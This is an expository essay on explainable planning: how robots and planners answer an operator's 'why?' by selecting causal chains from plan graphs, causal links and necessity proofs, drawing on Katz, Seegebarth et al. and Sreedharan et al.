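# Explaining an autonomous system's actions by causal chains of intentions and goals

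## What an operator asks and what a plan can answer

Some robots and software agents choose their actions by working from a goal to intentions and from intentions to actions. If such a system records these steps, a program can trace an action back to the goal it served and print that path when an operator, the person who supervises, directs or relies on the system, asks "why did you do that?" *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case, in which a robot returns from an exploration task and a supervisor wants to know what it did and why, which alternatives it considered, and where events departed from the plan.

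*A Cognitive Robotic Imitation Learning System Based on Cause-Effect Reasoning* (Katz, 2017) describes a two-armed robot that maintains a docking station for hard drives. Each slot has a light that turns red when the drive is faulty, and a switch that the robot must toggle before it inserts or removes a drive. A person first demonstrates the job in a simulated workshop by opening the dock, pressing the switch beside the red light, removing the faulty drive, picking up a spare from the top of the dock, inserting it in the empty slot, and closing the dock. Katz's program, CERIL (Cause-Effect Reasoning for Imitation Learning), infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then plans the robot's own way of achieving it, which may involve using a different slot, using a different arm, or passing the spare from one gripper to the other.

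Suppose the faulty drive is now drive 2 and the spare is drive 5. The robot's plan includes removing drive 2, and the operator asks, in the wording of Katz's interface, "why did you pickup drive 2 with right hand?"

One possible answer is the goal, "dock led 2 is green". Katz reasonably considers this a poor answer. The operator wanted the fault cleared, and so already knows the goal. The same answer would also apply to pressing the switch or fetching the spare, so it doesn't explain this action in particular. It leaves out the steps between the action and the goal: drive 2 had to come out of the slot to make room for the spare, and with the spare in place the light can go back to green.

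Printing the whole plan supplies the middle of the causal chain, along with everything else. Katz examined plans from 32 runs at the dock, and each contained between 16 and 50 intentions and actions, not counting arm movements. The full record also lists the facts that should hold before and after every step. Katz found such records barely intelligible even to the system's designers. People don't normally want a complete account of causes either. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, points out that the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops. The operator needs one well-chosen stretch of the plan. Katz extracts it from a causal plan graph, which links intentions and facts according to which intention gave rise to which.

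### Describing a plan

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, usually a list of facts such as "the right hand is empty", "drive 2 is in slot 2" and "light 2 is red". A *goal* is a set of states, any one of which the system is meant to bring about. For example, the goal of turning light 2 green includes many states, because the other drives can be arranged in different ways while light 2 is green.

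An *action* changes one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the system can carry it out, and its *effects* are the facts that it makes true or false (Katz calls them postconditions). Grasping drive 2 with the right hand has the precondition that the right hand holds nothing else. Its effects are that "the right hand is empty" becomes false and "the right hand holds drive 2" becomes true. In symbols, if S is the set of possible states, an action is a function

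a : S → S ∪ {Failure}

which returns the new state, or Failure if a precondition does not hold. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to some state in the goal set without returning Failure on the way.

These definitions already contain much of the answer to the operator's question. Removing drive 2 has an effect that a later action requires, because it empties slot 2, and the spare can go into slot 2 only if that slot is empty.

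An *intention* is a commitment to do something or make something true, adopted for the sake of a goal. In a planning program, it is an entry the program has queued, and the term does not imply that the program has a mind. A *hierarchical planner* starts with high-level tasks or goals and breaks them into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. How it breaks up a task can depend on the state. For example, if the intention is to turn off the switch at slot 2 and the gripper nearest the switch is empty, the planner queues one sub-intention, to press the switch, and breaks that into positioning the arm, closing the fingers and lowering the arm onto the switch. If the gripper is holding something, the planner adds steps to put the object down before pressing the switch and pick it up again afterwards. If a branch fails, for example because an arm cannot reach its target, the planner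 backs up and tries another.

An operator may see the robot set a drive down halfway through the job for no visible reason. Where the drive lies has nothing to do with the goal. The intention one level up, to free a hand for the switch, explains the action.

Much other work on explanation concerns BDI agents, which are programmed with explicit beliefs (a picture of the world), desires (what they should bring about) and intentions. Programmers typically write the agents' plans in advance, specifying what event triggers each plan and when it applies (Winikoff, 2026, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*).

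### Cause, purpose and correctness

An operator who asks "why?" may want to know what caused the action, what its purpose was, or be assured that it was the right thing to do. An answer to one of these questions can easily leave the others unanswered.

The red light, the earlier demonstration and the free right hand are among the causes of the pick-up. The shape of the robot is probably another. Katz reports that in a related task, swapping two drives, the slots were hard to reach with the left hand. The planner failed to plan a movement for the left arm, then found a solution that put the drives in with the right. Winikoff distinguishes facts that made an action possible, such as an empty hand, from reasons for choosing it over the other options. The distinction matters here because the operator asked about the right hand. "To make room for the spare" explains why drive 2 had to come out,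 but not why the robot used that hand.

The purpose of the pick-up comes after it in time, first as an empty slot, then a working drive in that slot, then a green light. Removing the drive causes the slot to be empty, but Katz observes that the order is reversed between intentions, where the intention that the slot be empty causes the intention to remove the drive. A purpose can therefore also be a cause, but only if the planner queued the action for that purpose, and not if the purpose merely fits the action.

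An operator can know an action's cause and purpose without knowing whether it was correct. Suppose the robot's camera had misread a green light as red. The robot would pull out a healthy drive, but the chain from the pick-up to the end goal would make as much sense as before, and every link would be a true account of how the plan came about.

People who watch robots do ask these questions separately. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 participants videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want a robot to answer. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative the robot could have taken. Questions about which goal the robot was pursuing (16 of them) and about whether it had done everything correctly (38, including "Is it cooked enough to be safe to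 eat?") fell into other categories. When participants rated the importance of each question, they rated questions about how the robot would handle problems and make sure its actions were correct highest, and why-questions had the second-lowest average. The participants were reacting to somebody else's robot in clips of about half a minute, so an operator with a failed drive might well rank the questions differently. Still, the ratings give some reason to doubt that even a good causal chain is all an operator wants.

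### Recorded and reconstructed explanations

Two systems can both answer "to make room for the spare" but arrive at that answer differently. One looks up the intention that led its planner to queue the action, which gives a recorded explanation. The other works out a reason that would make sense of the action, which gives a reconstructed explanation. BDI agents are well suited to recorded explanations. Sado and colleagues describe agents that log their past mental states and actions, so that an algorithm can later select the beliefs and goals relevant to a question. Their review uses "post-hoc" for methods whose explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. A reconstructed explanation may be *faithful*, meaning that it names what actually produced the behaviour, but the method does not guarantee this.

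Katz gives an example of how reconstruction goes wrong. The robot's left arm moves to the dock cabinet and releases drive 1 there. The goal may have been to put the drive on the cabinet, or to free a hand to press a switch. The movement is the same in both cases, so an observer has to guess from what comes before and after. The planner's record contains the intention that produced the movement.

The amount of guesswork can be large even under favourable conditions. CERIL itself has to infer intentions when it interprets a human demonstration, and Katz tested the algorithm for this on the Monroe Plan Corpus, a set of 5,000 artificial emergency-response plans whose true goals are known. The program received the sequence of actions, a partial reconstruction of the states, and a full library of which intentions can cause which actions. It finished 4,838 plans within ten minutes, and its list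 of possible explanations included the true goal for 99.1% of them, but the lists often had more than 1,000 entries. For example, a call to the federal emergency agency could be part of clearing a hazard from any road in the county. Preferring the simplest explanation cut the list to a single entry in about 80% of cases, although this rule had an advantage because every plan in the corpus came from one top-level goal.

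Language models have made reconstructed explanations easy to produce. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model answering for a robot without access to the relevant logs may confabulate, giving answers that are statistically likely but unrelated to what the robot did. They also describe an intermediate design, in which the robot's execution logs go into a database and the model retrieves and summarises the entries relevant to the question. The content then comes from a record, though the summary can presumably still distort it.

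The record in Katz's robot runs from the top-level intentions down to the individual grasp, but the top-level intentions are only CERIL's reconstruction of what the demonstrator meant. If that reconstruction is wrong, a causal chain from the record still gives the robot's actual reason for acting, which may be how the operator discovers the error.

### From diagnosis programs to robots

The need for explanation was already clear in the 1970s, the era of the medical expert system MYCIN. Medical diagnosis was also an early use for causal chains, since a program could trace a symptom back through a chain of intermediate causes to a disorder. Automated planning contributed the means to describe actions. The STRIPS planner represented them by logical preconditions and effects, and plan-space planners kept causal links, which record that one action produces a fact that a later action, or the goal,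 needs. According to Miller, work on explanation then slowed, and picked up again in the 2010s as researchers looked for ways to make AI systems easier to trust. Most of the new work was about machine learning, for instance why a classifier had given an image a certain label, and much less was about agents with goals. For BDI agents, Harbers and colleagues extracted reasons using fixed patterns, and Winikoff and colleagues later defined a general algorithm. Katz's causal plan graph, from 2017, did a similar job for hierarchical planners. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reviews later robots, some of which draw their explanations from causal links and others from behaviour trees or Bayesian networks. It also notes that when a robot's behaviour comes from a black-box model, as it does with much of deep learning, the reasons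 behind it are not accessible.

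## Choosing which causal chain to show

A causal plan graph contains facts and *aims*. An aim is any intention, sub-intention or action that the planner has adopted. Links run from each fact to the aims that made it true, and from each aim to its sub-aims and to the facts it needs. To explain an action, Katz's program follows these links from an end goal, which is a fact in the plan's final state, to the action.

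Several end goals can usually explain the same action, and many paths can lead from each end goal to the action. In a simplified plan for replacing drive 2, lowering the spare into slot 2 is the last part of a larger aim, "put drive 5 in slot 2". The robot completes both when the light turns green, so the graph links the fact "light 2 is green" to both. Both also need slot 2 to be empty, so a path from the green light to the empty slot can go through the larger aim, through the smaller one, or through the larger and then the smaller. A plan with seven such stages in a row would have 3⁷ = 2,187 paths from one end to the other. All would be valid, since every link would be a true record of how the plan came about, but the operator would learn nearly the same thing from most of them.

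To choose which causal chains to show, Katz's program first removes aims that involve only movement and fills in missing links. It then gives each link a weight, finds the paths with the lowest total weight, and turns those paths into text.

### From thousands of chains to a few

The program starts by pruning every branch of the plan in which the robot moves but no fact in its description of the world changes. Positioning an arm is a typical example. This makes the graph smaller, but an operator then can't ask why the arm took an odd route to the dock.

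The program then compares each state with the next and adds any links the planner left out, connecting facts to the aims that made them true and to earlier copies of themselves. There are already too many paths, but a new link can provide a shortcut, and the program will later keep only the shortest paths.

"Shortest" here means cheapest. Most links cost 1. This includes postcondition links, which run from a fact to the aim that makes it true, and aim links, which run from an aim to its sub-aims. Persistence links, which run from a fact to the same fact one step earlier, cost 0, because a slot that stays empty for ten steps takes no longer to explain than one that stays empty for one. Precondition links, which run from an aim to a fact it needs, cost

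1 − (1/2)^d

where d is the number of levels between the aim and the top of the plan. The cost is 0 for a top-level aim, 0.5 one level down, 0.75 two levels down, and so on towards 1. The purpose is to favour chains that go through higher-level aims, which are presumably closer to how a person would describe the job.

Katz's wording here is slightly confusing because he assigns the reduced cost to precondition links "from a predicate p to an aim a", after defining those links as running from the aim to the predicate (his term for a fact). The calculation below follows the definition. It compares the three paths from the green light to the pick-up of drive 2, assuming that "put drive 5 in slot 2" is a top-level aim and "lower drive 5" is one level below it.

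| Link | Through both aims | Through "lower drive 5" only | Through "put drive 5 in slot 2" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "light 2 is green" to an aim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From the larger aim to the smaller one | 1 | – | – |
| From the aim to "slot 2 is empty" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From "slot 2 is empty" to the same fact earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From "slot 2 is empty" to "pick up drive 2" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
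| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The program displays the chain with a total weight of 2. If precondition links had a weight of 1, like most other links, the totals would be 4, 3 and 3, and the weights would not favor "put drive 5 in slot 2" over "lower drive 5". Katz's sentence, read literally, gives the lower weight to links from facts to aims, which would change the totals but not the order of the chains.

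The discount can also give a chain with more links the lower cost. A chain of seven links whose intermediate aims are all at the top level has a cost of 4, compared with 4.75 for a chain of five links through aims three levels down. Katz describes the formula as a heuristic that gives reasonable results at the dock and may not work well elsewhere. He suggests a later system could learn the costs from users' feedback.

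To find the cheapest chains, the program uses a version of the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The algorithm keeps a table D of the lowest cost found so far between each pair of nodes. It then takes each node k in turn and checks, for every pair i and j, whether a detour through k would be cheaper:

D(i, j) ← min( D(i, j), D(i, k) + D(k, j) )

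Once k has run through all the nodes, the table holds the lowest costs. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of nodes, which is manageable for a graph of this size, whereas listing every path would quickly become impossible. The program stores the lowest-cost chains separately for each pair of an aim and a terminal (a fact in the final state that could serve as an end goal), so each answer covers only one end goal.

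The last step is to turn the chain into text. If a fact persists over several steps, the program mentions it once. It also leaves out a fact that merely repeats the aim before it. For example, the aim "put drive 1 at slot 1" makes two facts true, "drive 1 at slot 1" and "right gripping nothing". If the chain continues through the drive's position, the program can omit that fact because the aim already includes it, but if the chain continues through the empty gripper, the text has to mention the gripper. The program can't identify these repetitions itself, so whoever sets up the system for a new job must write a function that does, along with the wording for every aim and fact. The graph search would work for any hierarchical planner, but the readability of the answers depends on this handwritten part.

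### What the operator sees

The interface window shows one aim at a time, phrased as a why-question, with three-dimensional pictures of the workshop as the robot expects it to look just before and just after. A drop-down menu lists the end goals that could explain the aim. When the operator picks one, the interface displays a lowest-weight chain connecting the two. If several chains tie, the operator can page through them, in arbitrary order, and vote each one up or down. Other buttons move to the previous or next step of the plan, or to a higher or lower level. Advanced users can also open the whole graph.

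Katz illustrates this with a plan for swapping drives 1 and 3. At one point the robot moves drive 1 to its right gripper. According to the displayed chain, this frees drive 1's old slot for drive 3, and moving drive 3 then frees the slot that drive 1 needs. The end goal alone would explain this action badly, because the goal is for drive 1 to be in a slot and the robot is taking it out of one.

Even with the menu, the operator must make the difficult choice of which end goal to ask about. The votes are meant to provide data for later improving the rules that choose among chains, but Katz reports no votes from users.

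### How much the filter removes

To test the procedure, Katz took one of the smallest and one of the largest graphs from his 32 runs at the dock and counted the chains for every pairing of an aim with an end goal. The worst cases had 1,000 or more. After the program discarded all but the lowest-cost chains, each pairing had one to three left.

This is a large reduction, and some such reduction is necessary before anyone can ask people which chains they prefer. But it doesn't measure whether an operator understands the chains that remain. Almost any rule that keeps only the lowest-cost chains will leave very few. If Katz had assigned the costs at random, exact ties would have been rare, and nearly every pair would have ended up with a single chain. So the counts can't show that his costs pick out the right chains. For that he relied on his own inspection of the answers, which he found "reasonably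 compelling and intuitive". He left tests with users to future work.

### Other ways to be simple

Length is only one way to measure simplicity. Earlier in the dissertation, Katz compared seven parsimony criteria (rules for preferring simpler explanations) on the Monroe corpus, where the task was to infer someone else's intentions from their actions. A criterion that helps a program find the true explanation among many candidates, as that task requires, needn't help it choose a useful one from a causal plan graph, where the explanations are already true.

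Katz ran the comparison twice, first on the original corpus. For the second run, he removed each plan's single top-level goal from the program's library, so the program had to explain each plan by a sequence of smaller intentions. He measured accuracy in that run on the 2,861 plans that still had one clearly correct answer. The table shows the share of plans whose true explanation survived the filter, counting only plans for which the filter finished in time.

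| What the rule prefers | Original corpus | Modified corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest top-level intentions | 100% | 99.9% |
| No superfluous top-level intentions | 100% | 100% |
| Deepest causal chain | 100% | 99.8% |
| Greatest depth for the shallowest chain | 100% | 100% |
| Fewest distinct people, places and objects | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Most intentions and actions in total | 43.5% | 82.6% |
| Fewest causal links in total | 23.0% | 22.2% |

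A rule that discards almost no explanations can score high in this table, because it will rarely discard the correct one. In one demonstration the person stacked toy blocks to form the letters "UM", and the program found 8,192 possible explanations. Ruling out superfluous intentions left all 8,192, and so did both of the rules about depth. Preferring the fewest top-level intentions left one, as did preferring the fewest distinct objects.

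On the modified corpus, the rule of fewest top-level intentions became much less selective, leaving more than 100 candidates for 42.3% of plans. Choosing the explanations with the fewest distinct people, places and objects worked better. It left a single candidate for 56.9% of plans and at most 16 for about 90%, though it lost the true explanation in roughly one plan in twenty. This rule favors explanations whose parts involve the same people, places and objects. If a work crew is on its way to the town of Mendon, for instance, the rule favors an explanation in which the crew's next job is a wreck on a road from Mendon over one in which the wreck is somewhere else. A similar rule for causal chains, which Katz didn't try, might favor the chain that mentions the fewest drives, slots and hands.

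He does argue that the results on inferring intentions and the results on filtering chains together support parsimony as a general principle for causal reasoning in AI. In the Monroe tests, however, the rule most similar to "show the shortest chain" preferred the fewest causal links and was the least accurate of the seven. The rule that preferred the deepest chains almost never discarded the correct answer. The tasks are too different for this to refute the shortest-chain rule, but it does mean that "parsimony" can lead to opposite choices depending on what one counts, and the dissertation offers no independent reason for counting links when explaining a plan.

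There is also some evidence that explanations can be too short. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the underlying causes they included. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when they received them. Complete but partly incorrect explanations helped them understand the system better, though they reduced trust. A filtered causal chain is correct and incomplete by design. Choosing a song is very different from maintaining a dock, but the result is a reason to let the operator ask for more, as Katz's interface does with its full graph.

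A fixed rule also gives everybody the same chain. Marfil and colleagues cite Sakai and Nagai's view that the answer to a why-question must suit the intentions of the person asking. A technician checking how the robot uses its grippers may want a different part of the chain from a manager who wants to know whether the dock is working again. Operators can partly show what they want to know by naming an alternative, as in "why the right hand instead of the left?", which narrows down the relevant links.

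### Which links people cite

Psychologists have found that people prefer simple explanations. Miller describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. People preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to three separate explanations: that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. Lombrozo later found that some of this preference remained even when people had figures showing that the separate causes were more likely. But the participants in these experiments were counting causes, not the steps between a cause and its effect. A single cause linked to its effect by a long chain would count as simple for them, but Katz's measure penalizes long chains.

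Work on causal chains bears more directly on which steps to mention. *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) found that people tended to prefer the most recent cause in chains of physical events. But when an earlier cause was a human action, people traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. So the cause people cite depends on what kind of cause it is as well as where it falls in the chain.

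The reason voluntary actions make such good explanations is less clear. In their second experiment, Hilton and colleagues compared people's preferences with their judgements of sufficiency (roughly, whether the cause is enough to produce the outcome) and covariation (whether the outcome tends to occur with the cause and not without it). Sufficiency predicted the preferences better, and accounted for part of the advantage of voluntary actions. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four earlier experiments on chains that ended badly, for example in a forest fire. There, how far people thought society could control a cause accounted for the preference for voluntary actions. How much the cause raised the probability of the outcome generally did not predict that preference. This makes sense if people use explanations to decide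 what to change, since they can discourage carelessness with matches but can't do much about a dry wind.

These findings need care when applied to a robot, because the participants explained outcomes by what came before them, while an operator asks about an action and is told its purpose. Every aim in a causal plan graph is also an intention, so a preference for intentions over physical causes doesn't help in choosing between aims. The preference may instead suggest that the chain stops too early. The robot at the dock adopted its top-level aims because a person had demonstrated the job. If operators reason like the participants, they may want the explanation to go back to that person, who could also demonstrate the job differently. Katz's chains stop at a fact in the final state, so they leave out the demonstration.

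Miller also reviews an experiment on chains in which an earlier event makes a later one possible. Ice on a road caused an accident, and participants learned that the water came from someone spraying the road deliberately, from someone wetting it unintentionally, or from a storm. They rated the deliberate act the best explanation and the storm the worst. When the earlier and later events were of the same kind, participants showed little preference for the later one and treated both as necessary. The dock plan is similar because removing drive 2 makes it possible to insert the spare, and the same robot does both deliberately. This modestly supports showing several links of the chain, as Katz does, rather than only one.

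People also tend to cite what is unusual. In an example that Miller takes from Hilton and Slugoski, faulty seals are a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch. A filter for causal chains could likewise drop facts that hold in every run at the dock and keep those specific to the run being explained. Katz's costs depend only on the type of link and the level of the aim, so a routine fact gets the same cost as a surprising one.

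They also ignore how reliably an action leads to the goal. *Explanations in Causal Chains* reports two experiments in which people saw A cause B and B cause C in a single example of an unfamiliar kind of thing. They judged A crucial to C, but thought it a worse explanation when they learned that A did not lead to C in other examples of the same kind. At the dock, removing the faulty drive is part of getting a green light whenever a faulty drive fills the slot, but putting a drive down to free a hand helps only when the robot's hands are full. The green light may therefore be a satisfying reason for the removal, but the operator may need a nearer reason for putting the drive down, which is that the robot needed a free hand to press the switch.

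## Causal links and proofs that a step is needed

Katz's chains pass through the robot's intentions, so they depend on a planner that records intentions. Most work on explaining plans instead uses *causal links*, which join one action directly to another. A causal link has three parts:

(producer, fact, consumer)

The producer is an action that makes the fact true, the consumer is a later action that has the fact as a precondition, and no action in between makes it false. One link at the dock is (pick up drive 2, "slot 2 is empty", lower drive 5 into slot 2). In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz also allow "Init" as the producer of a fact that is true from the start, and "Goal" as the consumer of a fact in the goal. The dock plan therefore has a second link, (lower drive 5 into slot 2, "light 2 is green", Goal), and the two links form a chain from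 the pick-up to the goal.

Causal links come from partial-order planners, which start with only the initial state and the goal. The planner picks a fact that the goal needs, adds an action that produces it, and stores a causal link from the action to the goal. It then does the same for the new action's preconditions. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) describes the links as records of decisions about the role each step plays in achieving the goal. In this kind of planner, a causal link is a recorded explanation, because the planner added the action to supply that fact.

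Planners that search forward from the initial state usually store no links, but a program can recover them from the finished plan. Take a simplified plan for the dock:

1. Press the switch at slot 2.
2. Pick up drive 2.
3. Put drive 2 on top of the dock.
4. Pick up drive 5.
5. Lower drive 5 into slot 2.

For each precondition of each action, the program searches backwards through the plan for the nearest action that produces the required fact. Step 5 needs slot 2 to be empty, so the program checks steps 4 and 3, finds that step 2 emptied the slot, and adds the link. Step 4 needs an empty right hand. The hand was also empty at the start, but the program stops at step 3, the nearest action that emptied it. If the search reaches the beginning without finding a producer, the fact must have been true from the start. Lindner and Olz note that the whole procedure takes only polynomial time. However,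 choosing the nearest producer is a convention. When several actions produce the same fact, the program may pick one that the planner included for another reason. A recovered link is therefore closer to a reconstructed explanation, which correctly describes how the plan works but may not match how the plan came about.

Causal links join events, while a causal plan graph links intentions and the facts they concern. The causal link above therefore points forward in time, from removing drive 2 to inserting the spare, while the links between Katz's intentions point the opposite way. An ordinary list of causal links also leaves out larger aims such as "put drive 5 in slot 2", because the robot never executes them as single actions.

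### Four rules for necessity

*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) combines causal links with a hierarchy of tasks and treats explanation as logical proof. The planner it describes produces instructions for a person, such as how to send someone a picture from a smartphone. The person enters the photo album, selects a picture, presses "send by e-mail", chooses a recipient and presses "send". The first two steps break down the abstract step "display picture", and the other three break down "send picture".

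The proofs use two kinds of facts about the plan. CR(s, p, s′) means that step s produces fact p for step s′, as in a causal link. DR(s, m, s′) means that the planner introduced s when it broke down s′ by method m. Four axioms then define when a step s is necessary, written Nec(s):

1. If CR(s, g, goal), then Nec(s). The step produces a fact that the goal includes.
2. If CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′), then Nec(s). The step produces a fact for another necessary step.
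3. If DR(s, m_top, top), then Nec(s). The step was in the initial plan that came with the problem. (For convenience, the system treats all such steps as parts of an imaginary top-level task.)
4. If DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′), then Nec(s). The step comes from breaking down a necessary step.

The second and fourth axioms both require s′ to be necessary, since serving a pointless step is no reason for doing something.

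Suppose the user asks why she has to enter the album. The proof, in plain words and starting from what the problem itself specifies, goes as follows:

1. "Send picture" was in the initial plan, so it is necessary (axiom 3).
2. Pressing "send by e-mail" comes from breaking down "send picture", so it is necessary (axiom 4).
3. Selecting a picture produces the fact "picture selected", which pressing "send by e-mail" needs. Selecting a picture is therefore necessary (axiom 2).
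4. Entering the album puts the phone in album mode, which selecting a picture needs. Entering the album is therefore necessary (axiom 2).

The proof answers the user's question when read from the last line to the first. The system of Seegebarth and colleagues produces only the proof, and another program turns it into speech, text or pictures.

### Moving to a higher level

The finished plan contains only executable steps, so its causal links connect only those. This is a problem when a proof reaches an abstract step that the planner inserted to supply a fact for another step. No larger task contains such a step, so axioms 3 and 4 can't explain it. Explanations that use only task breakdown also tend to be very short, because most hierarchies are only a few layers deep.

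Seegebarth and colleagues therefore let an abstract step inherit causal relations from its parts. For example, selecting a picture supplies the fact "picture selected", which pressing "send by e-mail" requires. Selecting a picture is part of "display picture", so the system infers that "display picture" also supplies this fact. Pressing "send by e-mail" is part of "send picture", so the system can also infer that "display picture" supplies the fact to "send picture". The system can then prove in another way that entering the album is necessary, because entering it is part of displaying a picture, which is necessary for sending one. This proof is probably the better explanation for someone who knows the phone well.

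When one part of a task supplies a fact that another part needs, the whole task shouldn't count as needing that fact. Pressing "send" requires a recipient, but "send picture" doesn't need one from outside, because choosing the recipient is part of the task. Seegebarth and colleagues describe this exception in words, but their printed axiom for passing needs from a part up to the whole task omits it. Taken literally, the axiom implies that choosing a recipient supplies a fact to "send picture", the task that contains that choice. This doesn't make any unnecessary step count as necessary, but it could produce circular explanations.

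Facts can also be too detailed for a good explanation. In the example, the goal is to have the picture attached to an e-mail and the e-mail sent. "You are sending the picture because the goal is to have it attached to an e-mail" is sound but silly. The planner's model therefore defines an abstract fact, "picture transferred", which holds if the person has either attached the picture and sent the e-mail, printed it and sent a fax, or attached it and sent a multimedia message. The system combines the two detailed facts, matches them to this definition, and concludes that "send picture" serves the goal of transferring the picture. Seegebarth and colleagues call this reason plausible, "albeit trivial".

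The system can also prove why one step must come before another. A producer must come before its consumer. If a third step would destroy the fact that the consumer needs, the planner will have put that step before the producer or after the consumer, and the record of that decision is the reason for the order. Abstract steps need more care because they can overlap. In a second version of the example, the user enters the album, finds no suitable picture, switches to the camera, takes one and then selects it. Taking the picture supplies something that "display picture" needs, but "display picture" has already begun, because entering the album is part of it. The system can therefore conclude only that taking the picture comes before the end of "display picture".

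### How many proofs there are

A program can easily find one proof that a step is needed. Nearly every step is in the plan either to supply a fact or as part of a larger task, so the program can follow any such relation upwards without reaching a dead end. Finding all the proofs is harder. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their prototype on a plan with 26 executable steps and 21 abstract ones, giving it two seconds per step on a normal desktop computer to generate as many explanations as it could. It found every explanation for 37 of the 47 steps.

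The number of explanations per step ranged from 1 to 8,147, with a mean of 961. The median, based on the paper's table of results, was only 58, and six steps had a single explanation. Steps early in the plan tend to have the most explanations, because the number of possible proofs can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal.

Katz found the same abundance at the dock, and the proofs don't reduce it because all of them are valid. Seegebarth and colleagues suggest choosing among them by length, the user's familiarity with the steps they mention, the importance of those steps, and level of abstraction. They didn't test any of these criteria. They also note that a program could leave out steps the user can fill in, although the result would no longer be a complete proof.

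### What the proofs guarantee

Seegebarth and colleagues show that if the planner is sound, every explanation is valid. This rules out plausible stories that have no basis in the plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner's model of the world is true. If a software update has removed the "send by e-mail" button but the model still includes it, the proof that the user needs to press it is still valid.

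Seegebarth and colleagues say explicitly that they call a step "necessary" if removing it from the given plan would stop that plan from working. This is weaker than saying that every working plan must include the step. For example, the user could have sent the picture by fax or multimedia message, and neither plan would include pressing "send by e-mail".

The four axioms don't quite establish even that. Suppose the phone is already in album mode and the plan still tells the user to enter the album. Entering the album produces the fact that selecting a picture needs, so it can be the producer in a causal link, and the axioms will prove it necessary even though the user could skip it. Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, make the general point that a redundant action can have a causal link, either because the fact was already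 true or because a later action would also have produced it. They use a stricter test, under which an action is *required* (or "well-justified") if the rest of the plan fails without it. This is quick to check for a plan with a fixed order of steps. If the order is only partly fixed, the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the plan.

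Deleting one action at a time can miss redundancy too. Suppose the robot at the dock puts drive 5 down for no reason and then picks it up again. If it skips only the first action, the pick-up fails because its hand is full, and if it skips only the second, it has no drive to insert. Each action therefore passes the test, although the robot could skip both. Catching such cases means checking whether any group of actions can be removed together, which is NP-complete even for a plan with a fixed order.

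### When outcomes are uncertain

So far every action has had a single outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, a causal link can start from one particular outcome of a step, as in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather*. But many systems that face uncertainty follow a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state instead of listing steps in advance. It is not obvious what removing an action from a policy would mean, because the action changes the state, and the next action depends on the new state.

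Sreedharan and colleagues solve this by looking at the sequences of actions that the policy could produce to reach the goal. An action is required in a state if every successful sequence from that state would fail without it, whatever the outcomes of the remaining actions. To check this, their program builds a new planning problem with two copies of each fact. It uses the first copy to track the state from which the policy chooses actions, and the second to check whether the actions' preconditions hold and whether the goal has been reached. The action being tested changes only the first copy. The program also treats each possible outcome as a separate action, so that an ordinary planner can choose the most helpful outcomes. If the planner still can't reach the goal, the action is required.

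In one example, a daily planner tells you to order donuts before you drive to work. This looks like a waste of time, because you want to arrive early enough to get a parking spot. The baker will send either maple-glazed donuts or strawberry ones with a coupon for a free milkshake. You will then meet either a security guard who accepts only maple-glazed donuts or one who takes a strawberry donut if you also bring him coffee. Whichever happens, you bribe a guard, park in the executive spot, take the executive elevator and reach the office.

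Following every possible route would make the explanation very long, so the program looks for facts that every successful route must include and that some later action, or the goal, needs. It picks the earliest of these that can't be achieved without the action. Here that fact is "security guard bribed", so the generalised causal link goes from ordering donuts to the bribe, and the program builds a chain from there to the office. An ordinary causal link would require the bribe to be an immediate effect of ordering donuts, which it isn't. The chain leaves out the kind of donut because that varies between routes.

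Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on policies for standard planning problems, running it on a 12-core machine. The table gives averages for each group of problems.

| Group | Problems | Required actions | Seconds to test an action | Seconds to find its link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 15 | 99.8% | 1.34 | 2.76 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 8 | 75.25% | 2.08 | 3.15 |
| Tireworld | 15 | 94.4% | 1.31 | 2.64 |
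| Zenotravel | 14 | 98.19% | 2.34 | 4.85 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 9 | 100% | 81.47 | 180.53 |

An operator waiting for an answer can accept a delay of a few seconds but not three minutes. The slow cases came mostly from the last four Triangle Tireworld problems, the largest of which had nearly 400,000 facts. Sreedharan and colleagues expect a better implementation to help, since theirs also duplicated facts that never change.

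The strict definition seems to me a more serious limitation than speed, because it excludes precautions. A driver who picks up a spare tyre in case of a puncture could still reach the goal without it if there is no puncture, so picking it up isn't required. Operators may well ask about such actions. Sreedharan and colleagues mention weaker definitions, such as being required on at least one route, but leave them for later work. They also note that a required action always has a generalised link but may not have a full chain to the goal.

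### Necessary this time, or every time

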